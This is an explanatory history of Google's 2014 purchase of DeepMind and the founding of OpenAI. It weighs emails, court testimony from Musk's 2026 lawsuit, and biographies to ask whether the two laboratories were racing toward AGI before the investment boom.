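# Google's purchase of DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI: an AI rivalry before the investment boom, 2014 to 2019

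## What were DeepMind and OpenAI, and what would count as a race between them?

DeepMind and OpenAI are artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories whose founders set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included the startup investor Sam Altman, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. From then until 2019, the two laboratories pursued the same goal and hired from the same small pool of people. This was before the capital boom, the period of very large outside investment in AI companies that began after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022.

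### The two laboratories

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and teenage games programmer who later took a doctorate in neuroscience, and AGI was his goal throughout, according to *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) biography of him. Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and Suleyman came from charity and policy work. After the sale, DeepMind stayed in London under its own name, funded by Google.

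In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it aimed to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to earn a financial return. Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator (YC), and Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, became co-chairs. Sutskever became research director, and Brockman, previously at the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. The donors had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The announcement does not mention Google, but Altman had written privately to Musk in May 2015 that if somebody was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

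| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind |
| Autumn 2012 | A neural network from the University of Toronto wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin |
| December 2013 | DeepMind presents a program that learns Atari video games from the screen image and the score |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| December 2015 | OpenAI launches |
| March 2016 | DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go |
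| September 2017 | OpenAI's founders negotiate over a for-profit company and fall out over who would control it |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI's board |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces a capped-profit company, which limits investors' returns and leaves the nonprofit in control |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |

### Neural networks, GPUs and the hiring that followed 2012

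Both laboratories focused on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. To train the network, engineers feed it examples, measure the error in its output and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this millions of times. The weights can end up encoding a rule for recognising a cat, for example, without anyone having written it. Using networks with many layers is called deep learning. In its announcement, OpenAI credited this technique, by then decades old, with the field's recent surprises.

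Training an AI system consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding large blocks of numbers. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work because video games need the same kind of arithmetic done in parallel, and chip makers had spent years making it fast and cheap. Researchers call the processing power used to train and run AI systems "compute".

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, which asks programs to sort photographs into a thousand categories. They had trained it on two GPUs of the kind sold to gamers. The right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for about 15 percent of the pictures, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. Teams in the contest had previously been competing over much smaller differences.

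Large companies took notice for commercial reasons. The method worked for speech as well as pictures and, a little later, for translation, so the same few experts could improve many products. It also got better with more data and compute, which companies like Google and Facebook already had. They were short of experts, because only a handful of university groups had kept working on neural networks while the approach was out of fashion. In March 2013 Google bought the company that Hinton and the two students had formed, which had three people and no product. That December Facebook put Yann LeCun, another veteran of the field, in charge of a new laboratory. Because of Google's purchase, Sutskever was a Google employee when OpenAI's founders came looking for a research director.

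After 2012, anybody in the field would have hired more people and bought more GPUs, even without a rival, because the methods had started to work.

### Rivalry, race and three tests

Two organisations are rivals when they pursue the same goal and each watches the other. A race, as used here, is a rivalry in which each side speeds up, spends more or accepts more risk because of the other. Most of the difficulty is in telling whether the other side caused the change, and three tests help with this.

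**Does each side respond to the other's moves?** Timing alone is poor evidence, since both laboratories read the same papers and could arrive at the same project independently. The evidence is much stronger when a decision follows a rival's move and the decision-maker cited that move as a reason in a document written at the time.

**Does each side speed up or spend more because of the other?** Answering this means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rival, which nobody has observed. The closest substitute is evidence that a plan changed at a known moment, such as a budget increase, a higher salary offer or a project brought forward. A laboratory that grows steadily because its research is going well does not meet this test, even if it grows quickly.

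**Does each side take less care?** A laboratory taking less care could shorten its testing, release something hazardous earlier, or keep giving safety research lower priority. This test is the hardest to apply to the years before 2019, because the laboratories' best-known systems played games and few of them could have hurt anybody. The evidence has to come mostly from the laboratories' priorities and plans.

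Meeting the first test is enough for a rivalry. For a race, both laboratories must also meet the second or third test. If OpenAI hurried because of DeepMind, but DeepMind carried on much as it would have anyway, then OpenAI was pursuing DeepMind, not racing it. This is plausible because DeepMind had Google's backing, while OpenAI was a new nonprofit.

The people involved did talk of racing. Josh Achiam, who works at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 about a staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk explained his departure and his plan to pursue AGI elsewhere. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Achiam took Musk to be proposing a "race towards AGI" because Musk worried that whoever else got it first would do the wrong thing with it. Achiam and a few colleagues thought this unsafe and told Musk so. This account connects the second test to the third, since Musk's fear of a rival's intentions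 was his reason for speed, and that speed made others worry about safety. But Achiam was recalling the meeting eight years later, and he was describing what Musk meant to do after leaving, so his testimony is not evidence that OpenAI or DeepMind was cutting corners in 2018.

### Three sources of money

Whether a race needs abundant capital depends on what counts as capital, and the two laboratories lived on different kinds of money.

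DeepMind and OpenAI drew on three sources of money between them. Until 2014, DeepMind relied on investor capital, which is money supplied in exchange for a financial return. After the sale, it was funded from its parent company's profits. OpenAI relied in its first years on donations, which carry no claim to a return and which the donor decides each time whether to continue. It began to take investor capital in 2019. Google earned its money chiefly from advertising and could spend some of it on a laboratory without persuading outside investors that AGI would be profitable. A laboratory funded this way can have plenty of money even when most investors show little interest in it.

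OpenAI's founding donors included Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, and the software company Infosys. Such companies may have commercial reasons to give money to AI researchers. A public pledge also need not be legally binding, so it may never be paid in full.

The later boom was far larger. Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to KTVU, and by late November its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year.

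### The lawsuit and the evidence it produced

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's early years comes from a quarrel among its founders. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had broken a commitment to keep the laboratory a nonprofit and had enriched themselves in the process. OpenAI responded in court and also posted selected old emails on its website in March and December 2024. The lawsuit then made far more evidence public. By January 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) could draw on thousands of unsealed pages. Musk, Altman and Brockman all testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

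On May 18, 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The law allowed three years, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed both main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A related claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed with them. Jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict therefore leaves open whether the founders ever promised a permanent nonprofit and whether anyone broke such a promise. WNYC interpreted it to mean that jurors believed Musk had noticed the conduct in question more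 than three years before suing.

Each side has since described the result in its own favor. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). OpenAI says on a web page about the dispute that the jury ruled "after carefully weighing all the evidence", though the jury went no further than a question about dates.

The same habit affects the documents. One of Musk's court filings quoted him as insisting on a 2017 call that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the notes from that call, in which Musk asks how to move from a nonprofit to something essentially philanthropic that would also be a "B-corp or C-corp". A C-corp is an ordinary American company, and the founders used "B-corp" to mean a company with a stated public purpose that can still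 take investors. The longer passage changes the meaning a good deal. But OpenAI's version is also selective. It adds highlighting and commentary between the extracts, and omits text from the middle of one entry in Brockman's private journal.

That journal was the most contested document in the case. According to The Next Web, the judge wrote in January 2026 that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", while OpenAI's lawyers complained that Musk's side had picked them from hundreds of pages of private reflection. Both points can be true, since Brockman wrote candidly for no audience but lawyers chose the small portion that was published.

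Cross-examination corrects for some of this. Under questioning, Achiam acknowledged a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million. Brockman's was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk owned a competing company, xAI, and according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026), his three days on the stand brought out complications that cast some doubt on his story of simple betrayal.

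The court record probably makes the rivalry look stronger than it was, because both sides relied on presenting Google as a formidable opponent. Musk traced OpenAI's existence to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", according to testimony reported by Fortune (2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that the restructuring was necessary to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder. Cross-examination was unlikely to correct this bias, since neither side had much to gain from showing that DeepMind had made little difference to a given decision.

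Emails from 2015 to 2018 are better evidence because they were written years before the lawsuit, but their writers had other motives at the time. According to OpenAI, Musk told the others in late January 2018 that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He had been urging them for some months to merge OpenAI into Tesla, which gave him a strong reason to call independence hopeless, though he may well have believed it.

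The larger gap is on DeepMind's side. Neither DeepMind nor Google was a party to the case, so the released emails contain a lot about what OpenAI's founders thought of DeepMind but very little about what DeepMind's leaders thought of OpenAI. The main source for DeepMind's side is Mallaby's biography. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also drew on people with reason to disagree, including Sutskever and Suleyman, who was by then estranged from Hassabis. The range of witnesses is wide, but memory and self-justification affect interviews given years later as much as they affect testimony.

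As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to file a Form 990, the yearly public tax return that lists a US nonprofit's income and spending. DeepMind, as a British company, had to file annual accounts. These filings give totals without explaining motives, but they predate the lawsuit and follow fixed rules. They are also useful for checking figures that vary between accounts. For instance, coverage of the trial put Musk's contributions to OpenAI at $38 million, while an earlier account of his claims put them at $44 million.

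## Why did DeepMind sell itself to Google in 2014?

DeepMind's founders sold the company because they needed more money and compute than their investors would supply, and Google offered plenty of both. DeepMind was then just over three years old, with about 50 employees and no products on sale. Its leaders later spent years trying to regain some of its independence.

### The early investors

DeepMind's first important backer was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, who invested through his venture capital firm, Founders Fund. The founders reached him through the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference about advanced AI, according to the blogger millicosm in *Book Review*. Daily Research News' *Google Buys AI Start-Up DeepMind* (2014) lists Horizons Ventures, a Hong Kong firm, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, among the other investors. Musk also held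 a stake. The company was so obscure that Gannes mistook Tallinn for one of its founders in the article that broke the news of the sale, *Google to Buy Artificial Intelligence Startup DeepMind for $400M* (2014).

By then DeepMind had raised more than $50 million, according to an unnamed source quoted in ETCentric's *Deep Learning*. That was a lot for a company without a product. Some of it came from investors who were not mainly seeking a profit, and there were few of them. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not for the return. Tallinn was already funding research on the dangers of AI.

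DeepMind's funding was adequate in 2010 but grew uncomfortably short well before the sale, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography. Thiel had liked DeepMind at the start partly because hardly anyone else would have backed a company that aimed at AGI. By late 2012 he refused to invest further because he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The second objection made some sense for an investor who looked for bets that others were avoiding, since four companies were bidding against each other for three neural-network researchers that December. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre thing to think in 2012, and for most of the business world it was.

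### The auction of Hinton's company

The three were Hinton and his students Krizhevsky and Sutskever, who had recently had success in the ImageNet contest. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had offered Hinton $12 million for his work, according to an introduction to an extract from Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Hinton thought a large firm would pay far more to acquire a company than to hire the same few people from a university, so he created a company, DNNresearch, and asked a Toronto lawyer how to get the highest price for it. The lawyer suggested either hiring a professional negotiator, who might annoy the buyers, or holding an auction.

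Hinton chose the auction and ran it from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, where the field was holding its main yearly conference. According to *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021), the companies bid by email, and after each bid the others had an hour to raise it by at least a million dollars. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, which could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Hinton ended the auction while companies were still bidding and sold to Google, for $44 million according to BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*.

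That comes to almost $15 million a person. At that price, all the money DeepMind ever raised from investors would have paid for three researchers. Few people in the field cost nearly that much, but DeepMind was hiring in the same market as the firms that had just outbid it. The result that made neural networks look promising also made people who understood them expensive to hire, and DeepMind had no sales to cover the expense. Thiel's two objections therefore amounted to one, that large companies' interest in AI had made it expensive.

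The hiring continued through 2013, and Amazon joined in with a new laboratory that had offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore. Just after DeepMind's sale, the machine-learning researcher Braun (2014) wrote that companies had already invested heavily in the field, but not at the price Google paid for DeepMind.

### Three suitors

Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, led the deal himself, according to Gannes's sources. He may have first taken an interest because Musk had boasted to him about having a stake in DeepMind, a role the *Book review* calls "possibly important". Google already employed Hinton and many other specialists, and would probably have come across DeepMind sooner or later, since the startup was hiring people away from Google and Facebook, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*.

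Sources disagree about when Facebook approached DeepMind. According to ETCentric's summary, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies held serious talks in late 2013, which broke down for unclear reasons. The Christian Science Monitor dated Facebook's approach to 2012. The later date is more likely, because The Information cited several people familiar with the negotiations and Facebook was setting up its own AI laboratory then.

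The sources also disagree over who offered more. In February 2014 USI, the Swiss university where Legg had taken his doctorate, reported that analysts who had spoken to the *Financial Times* thought Google's terms were better (*Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars*, 2014). According to the *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned it down after talking to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg could not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both versions can be true if "terms" covered more than cash. If they conflict, Mallaby had better access than the analysts, but mostly to Hassabis, who comes out well in this version.

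Musk had drawn Page's attention to DeepMind, and in early 2014 he tried to buy it himself, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity. Accounts differ on whether he or Google promised DeepMind more autonomy, but his money looked less certain than Google's. Thiel had stopped investing, so Musk would have had to find other backers, and DeepMind would have had to raise money again every year or two. Musk resented the rejection and began to denounce Hassabis.

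### Why Hassabis chose Google

Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked spending his time on fundraising. According to the *Book review*, the deciding factor was that Google could credibly promise him enough compute. A wealthy individual could have provided a lot of money, but Google already had the data centres and the engineers to run them.

Hassabis gave Mallaby this explanation roughly a decade later, when everyone in AI knew how much compute mattered, so hindsight may have influenced it. But evidence from the time also supports it. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had won Hinton over by asking whether he would like to "run models that are 100 times bigger than anyone else's". Google was already using compute to recruit a year before it bought DeepMind. Hinton had also ended his auction early to go there,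 so he and Hassabis both seem to have passed up money for a better place to work.

OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money as independent laboratories, though with difficulty. The reviewer thinks DeepMind could have done the same, but those later cases are weak evidence about 2013. OpenAI raised its first billion dollars from investors in 2019, when it had several years of results to show, and the money came from Microsoft, one of the largest owners of data centres. In 2013 DeepMind had a program that could play seven Atari games. Perhaps a more patient fundraiser would have found the money, but no investor had yet financed an AGI laboratory on that scale, and DeepMind's earliest backer had just declined to invest further.

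The sale also made the founders rich. Hassabis alone received $136 million, according to *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, The Spectator's review of Mallaby's book. Facebook might have paid him more, so it is hard to argue that he chose Google for the money. The money may still have helped persuade him to sell rather than raise another round of funding.

### What Google paid

Google did not publish a price. Its spokeswoman confirmed the purchase to the news agency AFP but declined to comment further, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Later figures differ by more than half. Two come from later articles on other subjects. The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* covers a rigged image-recognition contest, and Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid* covers the end of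 DeepMind's talks with its parent company.

| Source | Date | Price reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gannes | January 2014 | $400 million |
| The Information, quoted by ETCentric | January 2014 | More than $500 million |
| USI | February 2014 | About $500 million |
| The Conversation | 2015 | £400 million (about $660 million) |
| Analytics India Magazine | 2021 | $600 million |
| The Spectator | 2026 | $650 million |

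The table uses the exchange rate from TechRadar's *Google buys AI start-up DeepMind to go with all of those terrifying robots*, which equated $400 million with £242 million in the week of the sale. At that rate, £400 million and $650 million are nearly equal.

The best-supported price is about $650 million. It fits the amount in pounds that British writers were using a year later and The Information's "more than $500 million", and it appears in coverage of a biography written with Hassabis's cooperation. Hassabis's reported proceeds also loosely fit it. They would be 21 percent of $650 million but 34 percent of $400 million, a large share for one of three founders after outsiders had invested $50 million. The $400 million figure came from unnamed sources on the day the news broke. Someone may have mistaken pounds for dollars, though there is no proof of that. Purchases of this kind also often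 include later payments to employees who stay, and reporters may have differed on whether to count them.

### A racing move, or an expensive hire?

Google did not explain in January 2014 why it bought DeepMind, so the evidence from that time comes from journalists and their sources. Gannes's sources said Google was buying the company largely for its staff. The price supports their account, since $650 million for about 50 people came to $13 million per person, slightly less per person than Google had paid for Hinton and his students.

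Some of the press did talk of a race. *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (Kopytoff, 2014) described "a new arms race in the Internet industry" in which companies would spend huge sums to keep up. Google's rivals in this race were Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook, and they were competing over better search results, more relevant advertisements, photo tagging and voice recognition, not AGI. One analyst in the article thought the point was to stay ahead of the competition, and doubted that anyone could ever trace a particular product to AI.

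Google may have had a more defensive motive. A source quoted by Re/code, in text reprinted in *Artificial intelligence company acquired by Google* (2014), described DeepMind as the "last large independent company" with a strong focus on AI. If Google hadn't bought it, Facebook might have, and Google would have lost the staff to a competitor. Buying DeepMind also meant Google no longer had to bid against it for researchers.

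According to Mallaby's biography, Musk, Zuckerberg and Page all tried to buy DeepMind within a few months. This strengthens the case for rivalry, but the evidence for a race is still rather thin. Musk boasted to Page as an investor in DeepMind, not as a competitor with his own project. Facebook's bid is better evidence, since Google may well have hurried or paid more because of it. But no document from Google's side has surfaced to show that it did, and Google won with the lower offer. Google was also spending freely on companies that had little to do with Facebook. In the same month it agreed to pay $3.2 billion for Nest, a maker of internet-connected thermostats, about five times what it paid for DeepMind, and it had recently bought several robotics firms.

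On this evidence, Google was competing with other internet companies for scarce researchers, and DeepMind employed an unusually large number of them. Page may personally have cared about AGI, as the *Book review* suggests when it credits Google's founders with a better grasp of AI's future than their successor had. But nobody was racing him to build it, since OpenAI did not yet exist and Facebook was hiring for much the same commercial reasons as Google.

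### The conditions

The founders had reservations about selling. DeepMind stayed in London and kept considerable freedom over its research. The Information reported that DeepMind had pressed Google to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of its technology, and in later interviews, the founders described a ban on military and intelligence uses.

Neither side published the agreement, so its exact wording is unknown, but the founders would clearly have had trouble enforcing it. Once Google owned the company, they could complain in public or resign, and either would have damaged the laboratory they were trying to protect. Suleyman pushed hardest for a board on ethics and safety. Such a board could have helped if it had included outsiders with the power to block a project. Google never named its members. A meeting in 2015 went badly for DeepMind, since some of those who attended later helped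 found OpenAI.

DeepMind's founders had asked for a board that would act as a check on Google. By 2021 it was unclear what had become of that original board, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a Verge article. By then, a board staffed mostly by Google executives oversaw DeepMind's work.

### The attempts to leave

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet, which held some of its more speculative businesses as separate companies. DeepMind's leaders wanted more independence than this. Hassabis and Suleyman recruited Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early donor to OpenAI, who pledged $1 billion to help DeepMind break away, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*. Lawyers and bankers then spent three years pressing Google to let the laboratory go. Relations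 with Sundar Pichai, who had succeeded Page as Google's chief executive, were tense around 2017. The *Book review*'s summary of Mallaby portrays Pichai as somewhat short-sighted about AI, and Google's founders as no longer active enough to offset this.

DeepMind's managers proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report. They argued that a single company should not control powerful AI, and OpenAI's founders had a similar objection to Google. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the talks had lasted two years, while Mallaby gives three, but the shorter period may cover only the last phase.

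DeepMind probably could not have won its independence. Google owned the company, paid its staff, supplied its compute and did not need Hoffman's $1 billion. DeepMind was by this time losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, so that money would have lasted a few years at most, after which Hassabis would have been raising money again. An independent DeepMind would also have had to rent its compute, quite possibly from Google. Hassabis had sold the company to avoid these problems, and they had grown since.

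DeepMind lost most of its remaining independence after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to speed up its work (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Google's money has since come to look like an advantage. Axios notes that DeepMind is the only leading laboratory that does not have to prepare a stock-market listing while it competes. Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August 2026 to become the unit's chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs it as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

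## Why did OpenAI's founders set up a rival to Google in 2015?

OpenAI's founders believed that somebody was going to build AGI, that Google would probably get there first, and that no single company should control it. Altman and Musk set out this reasoning in emails from May 2015 onwards, years before a lawsuit gave them a reason to slant their accounts. Musk also had personal reasons, though the evidence for those is mostly people's memories. At DeepMind, Hassabis had hoped that one careful project could build AGI without rushing, but the founding of OpenAI ended that hope.

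### Musk's quarrel with Page

Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade. Musk often slept at Page's house when he visited Silicon Valley, and Page said in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, according to Fortune (2023). They had argued about AI before, and at one of Musk's birthday parties in Napa Valley they quarreled about it in front of the other guests.

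*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes the argument between Page and Musk. Page expected humans to merge with machines eventually, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. Musk said that if this happened, the machines would destroy humanity. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since that would be the next stage of evolution. He thought consciousness would be as valuable in a machine as in a person. Musk wanted safeguards, and Page called him a "specieist", someone biased in favour of his own species.

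If these accounts are right, Page was more optimistic than Musk about keeping AI safe and also saw less to regret if machines replaced people. He ran the company that owned DeepMind. Both accounts rely on memory, but Metz and colleagues spoke to two of the guests, so it is hard to doubt that the quarrel took place.

The date of the quarrel is less certain, and it affects how much the quarrel can explain. Isaacson puts the party in 2013, and Metz and colleagues put it in July 2015. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk also dated the conversation to 2015 when he testified that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult. The later date fits better with Page's warm remarks in 2014. But Altman proposed the laboratory in May 2015 and Musk agreed to a plan for it in June, so an insult in July cannot be the reason it exists. If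 the quarrel happened in 2013, Musk waited two years before backing such a laboratory. The insult may explain some of his zeal, but his long disagreement with Page probably mattered more.

### Altman's proposal

On the evening of May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He thought it could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, while the staff would be paid like startup employees if the project worked. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

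That same month Musk met privately with President Obama, explained the risk and suggested regulating AI. According to Isaacson, Musk came away thinking that Obama understood but would not act.

Altman sent a fuller plan on June 24. He wanted the laboratory to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because he considered a distributed future the safest. He also wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building in Mountain View, near Google's headquarters. Altman proposed five people to govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Researchers would receive shares in YC's startups,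 so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

The founders planned to be first themselves, not just to provide a check on whoever was first. This plan also left a good deal of power in a few hands. Five technology millionaires and billionaires are a broader group than Google's management, but they were also unelected. The philosopher Patrick Lin made a similar point when OpenAI launched, asking who would define the "good outcome" it promised (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015).

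By November the plan had changed. Musk, Altman and Sutskever would sit on the board and choose two outsiders to join them, and the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Emails published by OpenAI (2024) show that Musk, who became one of its two co-chairs, disliked the structure and thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. In its announcement three weeks later, OpenAI said that being a nonprofit freed it to act for everyone's benefit.

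### The ethics board at SpaceX

DeepMind's ethics board met for the first time on August 14, 2015, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Page, Google's other co-founder Sergey Brin and its chairman Eric Schmidt attended. Reid Hoffman and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, also attended, according to ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a fuller version of the article by Metz and colleagues.

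DeepMind's founders told the board that they were pressing ahead with the technology and knew it carried serious risks. Suleyman gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", warning that AI could spread disinformation and destroy so many jobs that the public would turn on Google. He thought Google would have to share its wealth, perhaps through a universal basic income. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt called the worries overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. Musk decided the board was worthless, Isaacson writes, and it never met again.

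Isaacson places this meeting before Musk's conversation with Obama and his approach to Altman, which suggests that disappointment with the board led to OpenAI. If the August date is right, that order is wrong, because the emails show that Musk had accepted Altman's plan seven weeks earlier. ABS News Service's version attributes the precise date, and the rest of the scene, to three people familiar with the meeting. Some time that summer, Musk and Altman also had dinner with several researchers at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park. The dinner was probably meant to recruit people for a project the two men had already agreed on, though several accounts treat it as OpenAI's beginning.

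Hassabis took the episode as a betrayal. In Mallaby's account, he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they used what DeepMind told the board to "double-cross him". The dates strengthen this complaint against Musk, who was hosting DeepMind's advisers while planning to compete with it. The case against Hoffman is weaker, since the record mentions him only as a donor in December and none of the released emails shows he was involved in the plan by August.

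It is also unclear what Musk or Hoffman could have used from the discussion. It reportedly covered jobs, disinformation and wealth, not how to build a neural network. They could have learned how confident DeepMind was and how little its owners worried, which may have been enough for Musk. The members may also have heard more than the witnesses have described. Hassabis evidently forgave Hoffman, whom he later recruited to help DeepMind leave Google.

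### The founding argument

No founder set the reasoning out formally, but the emails and interviews of 2015 amount to this:

1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever anyone does to prevent it.
2. Whoever builds it first may gain decisive power over everyone else.
3. Google is ahead.
4. So another laboratory, with better aims, should try to get there first.

Altman gave no reasons for the first premise in his email. Recent events partly supported it, since large companies had strong commercial reasons to keep improving neural networks, but few well-funded laboratories besides DeepMind were aiming at AGI. The premise also left open when AGI would arrive. Even if AGI was bound to come eventually, a second laboratory might bring it sooner, in which case the founders were changing something they treated as fixed. In March 2023, Musk said he feared he had done some things to accelerate AI (Mollman,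 2023, *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’*). The founders had also hardly exhausted the alternatives when they set up OpenAI. Their work on regulation until then seems to have consisted of Musk's talk with Obama and a public letter that Altman wanted to hold back until the laboratory was running.

The second premise depends on how fast AI improves. At the launch, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that AI should not belong to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human", a remark the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). If a system went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks, which people in the field call a hard takeoff, a lead of a few months could be decisive. If the same progress took many years, rivals could catch up and governments could step in. Alexander points out that Apple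 and Google overtook Microsoft after people had feared it would take over the internet.

The founders' fear of Google's lead therefore depended on the assumption that AI would progress quickly. But fast progress would also leave less time to test the system, for a well-meaning laboratory as much as for Google. Alexander thought that anyone with usable control over the first superintelligence would already have done better than people had a right to expect. On that view, progress fast enough to make beating Google urgent would also make hurrying more dangerous.

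Google was ahead in people and compute. Altman testified on May 12, 2026 that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google's lead made the attempt look hopeless (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). His testimony suited OpenAI's defence, which stressed the cost of competing with Google, but it agrees with what Musk wrote to the new staff on launch day. He told them they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" by organisations they knew well.

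DeepMind's lead over other labs did not mean it was close to AGI. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of building a "deep mind" in the next two or three years would probably rise above 10 percent, though perhaps not above 50. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. His forecast was better, since DeepMind had built nothing of the kind by 2019. Musk may have guessed high on purpose, since he wrote in the same email that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. A founder who follows that rule will tend to hurry even when the rival is far from AGI.

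Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs more support. The larger Google's lead was, the less likely a newcomer was to overtake it, so Altman's doubts were sensible given his own assumptions. The argument is strongest if the lead was alarming but still possible to close, and nobody in 2015 could have known that it was.

The founders also had to assume that they would handle AGI better than Google would. Lin doubted that removing the profit motive was enough, and cited Tesla's decision to test unfinished self-driving software on public roads. The founders had to assume, too, that a rival would not make Google less careful. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* disputes this, arguing that a credible close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it was on its own. That is plausible in principle, but at first DeepMind barely reacted. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR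 Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby described it as "super chill" in late 2015 and 2016, apart from trying to keep Sutskever from joining OpenAI, and said it stayed fairly unworried until ChatGPT.

### One careful project or many AIs

Hassabis believed the safest way to build AGI was through a singleton, a single project or authority that controls the most powerful AI and has no rival of comparable strength. Mallaby writes that Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre, where they would work only on building superintelligence safely. Like Altman, he compared his project to the Manhattan Project, though Altman was more interested in hiring the best people quickly.

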